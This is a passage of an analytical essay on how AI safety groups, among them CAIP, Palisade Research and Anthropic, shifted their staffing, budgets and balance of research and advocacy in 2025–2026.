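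Staffing and budgets are better evidence than essays of whether groups have changed their methods, but few figures have been published for 2025 and 2026. CAIP spent 2024 building a team of ten to lobby Congress. For 2025, it planned to focus on smaller bills about whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by AI companies, while still promoting its licensing system. This changed its emphasis, but it was still lobbying when it ran out of money. Palisade Research has moved slightly from research towards politics by hiring an experienced advocate, Dave Kasten, which is a firmer commitment than a statement but not a pivot.

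The largest shift in staff may have been towards Anthropic, which was already part of the old plan. *Have we already lost?* estimates that the company employed the largest share of the field's talent in 2024 and more than half of it by 2026, counting skilled people more heavily, but gives no headcount. Some readers thought this exaggerated, at least for policy and public opinion. The shift could be escalation of commitment, since people moved to Anthropic as other parts of the plan were failing. It could also be reasoned persistence, because a safety-minded company that leads the industry has more room to spend time and money on precautions. The author sees both the attraction and the danger of relying on one company's judgement.

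The balance between research and advocacy may have changed as well, but nobody seems to have checked. The July 2026 essay gives a ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate in the United States, which matches Green-Lowe's count from more than a year earlier. He wrote that compiling his list took only a few hours, so someone could repeat the count by the same rules.
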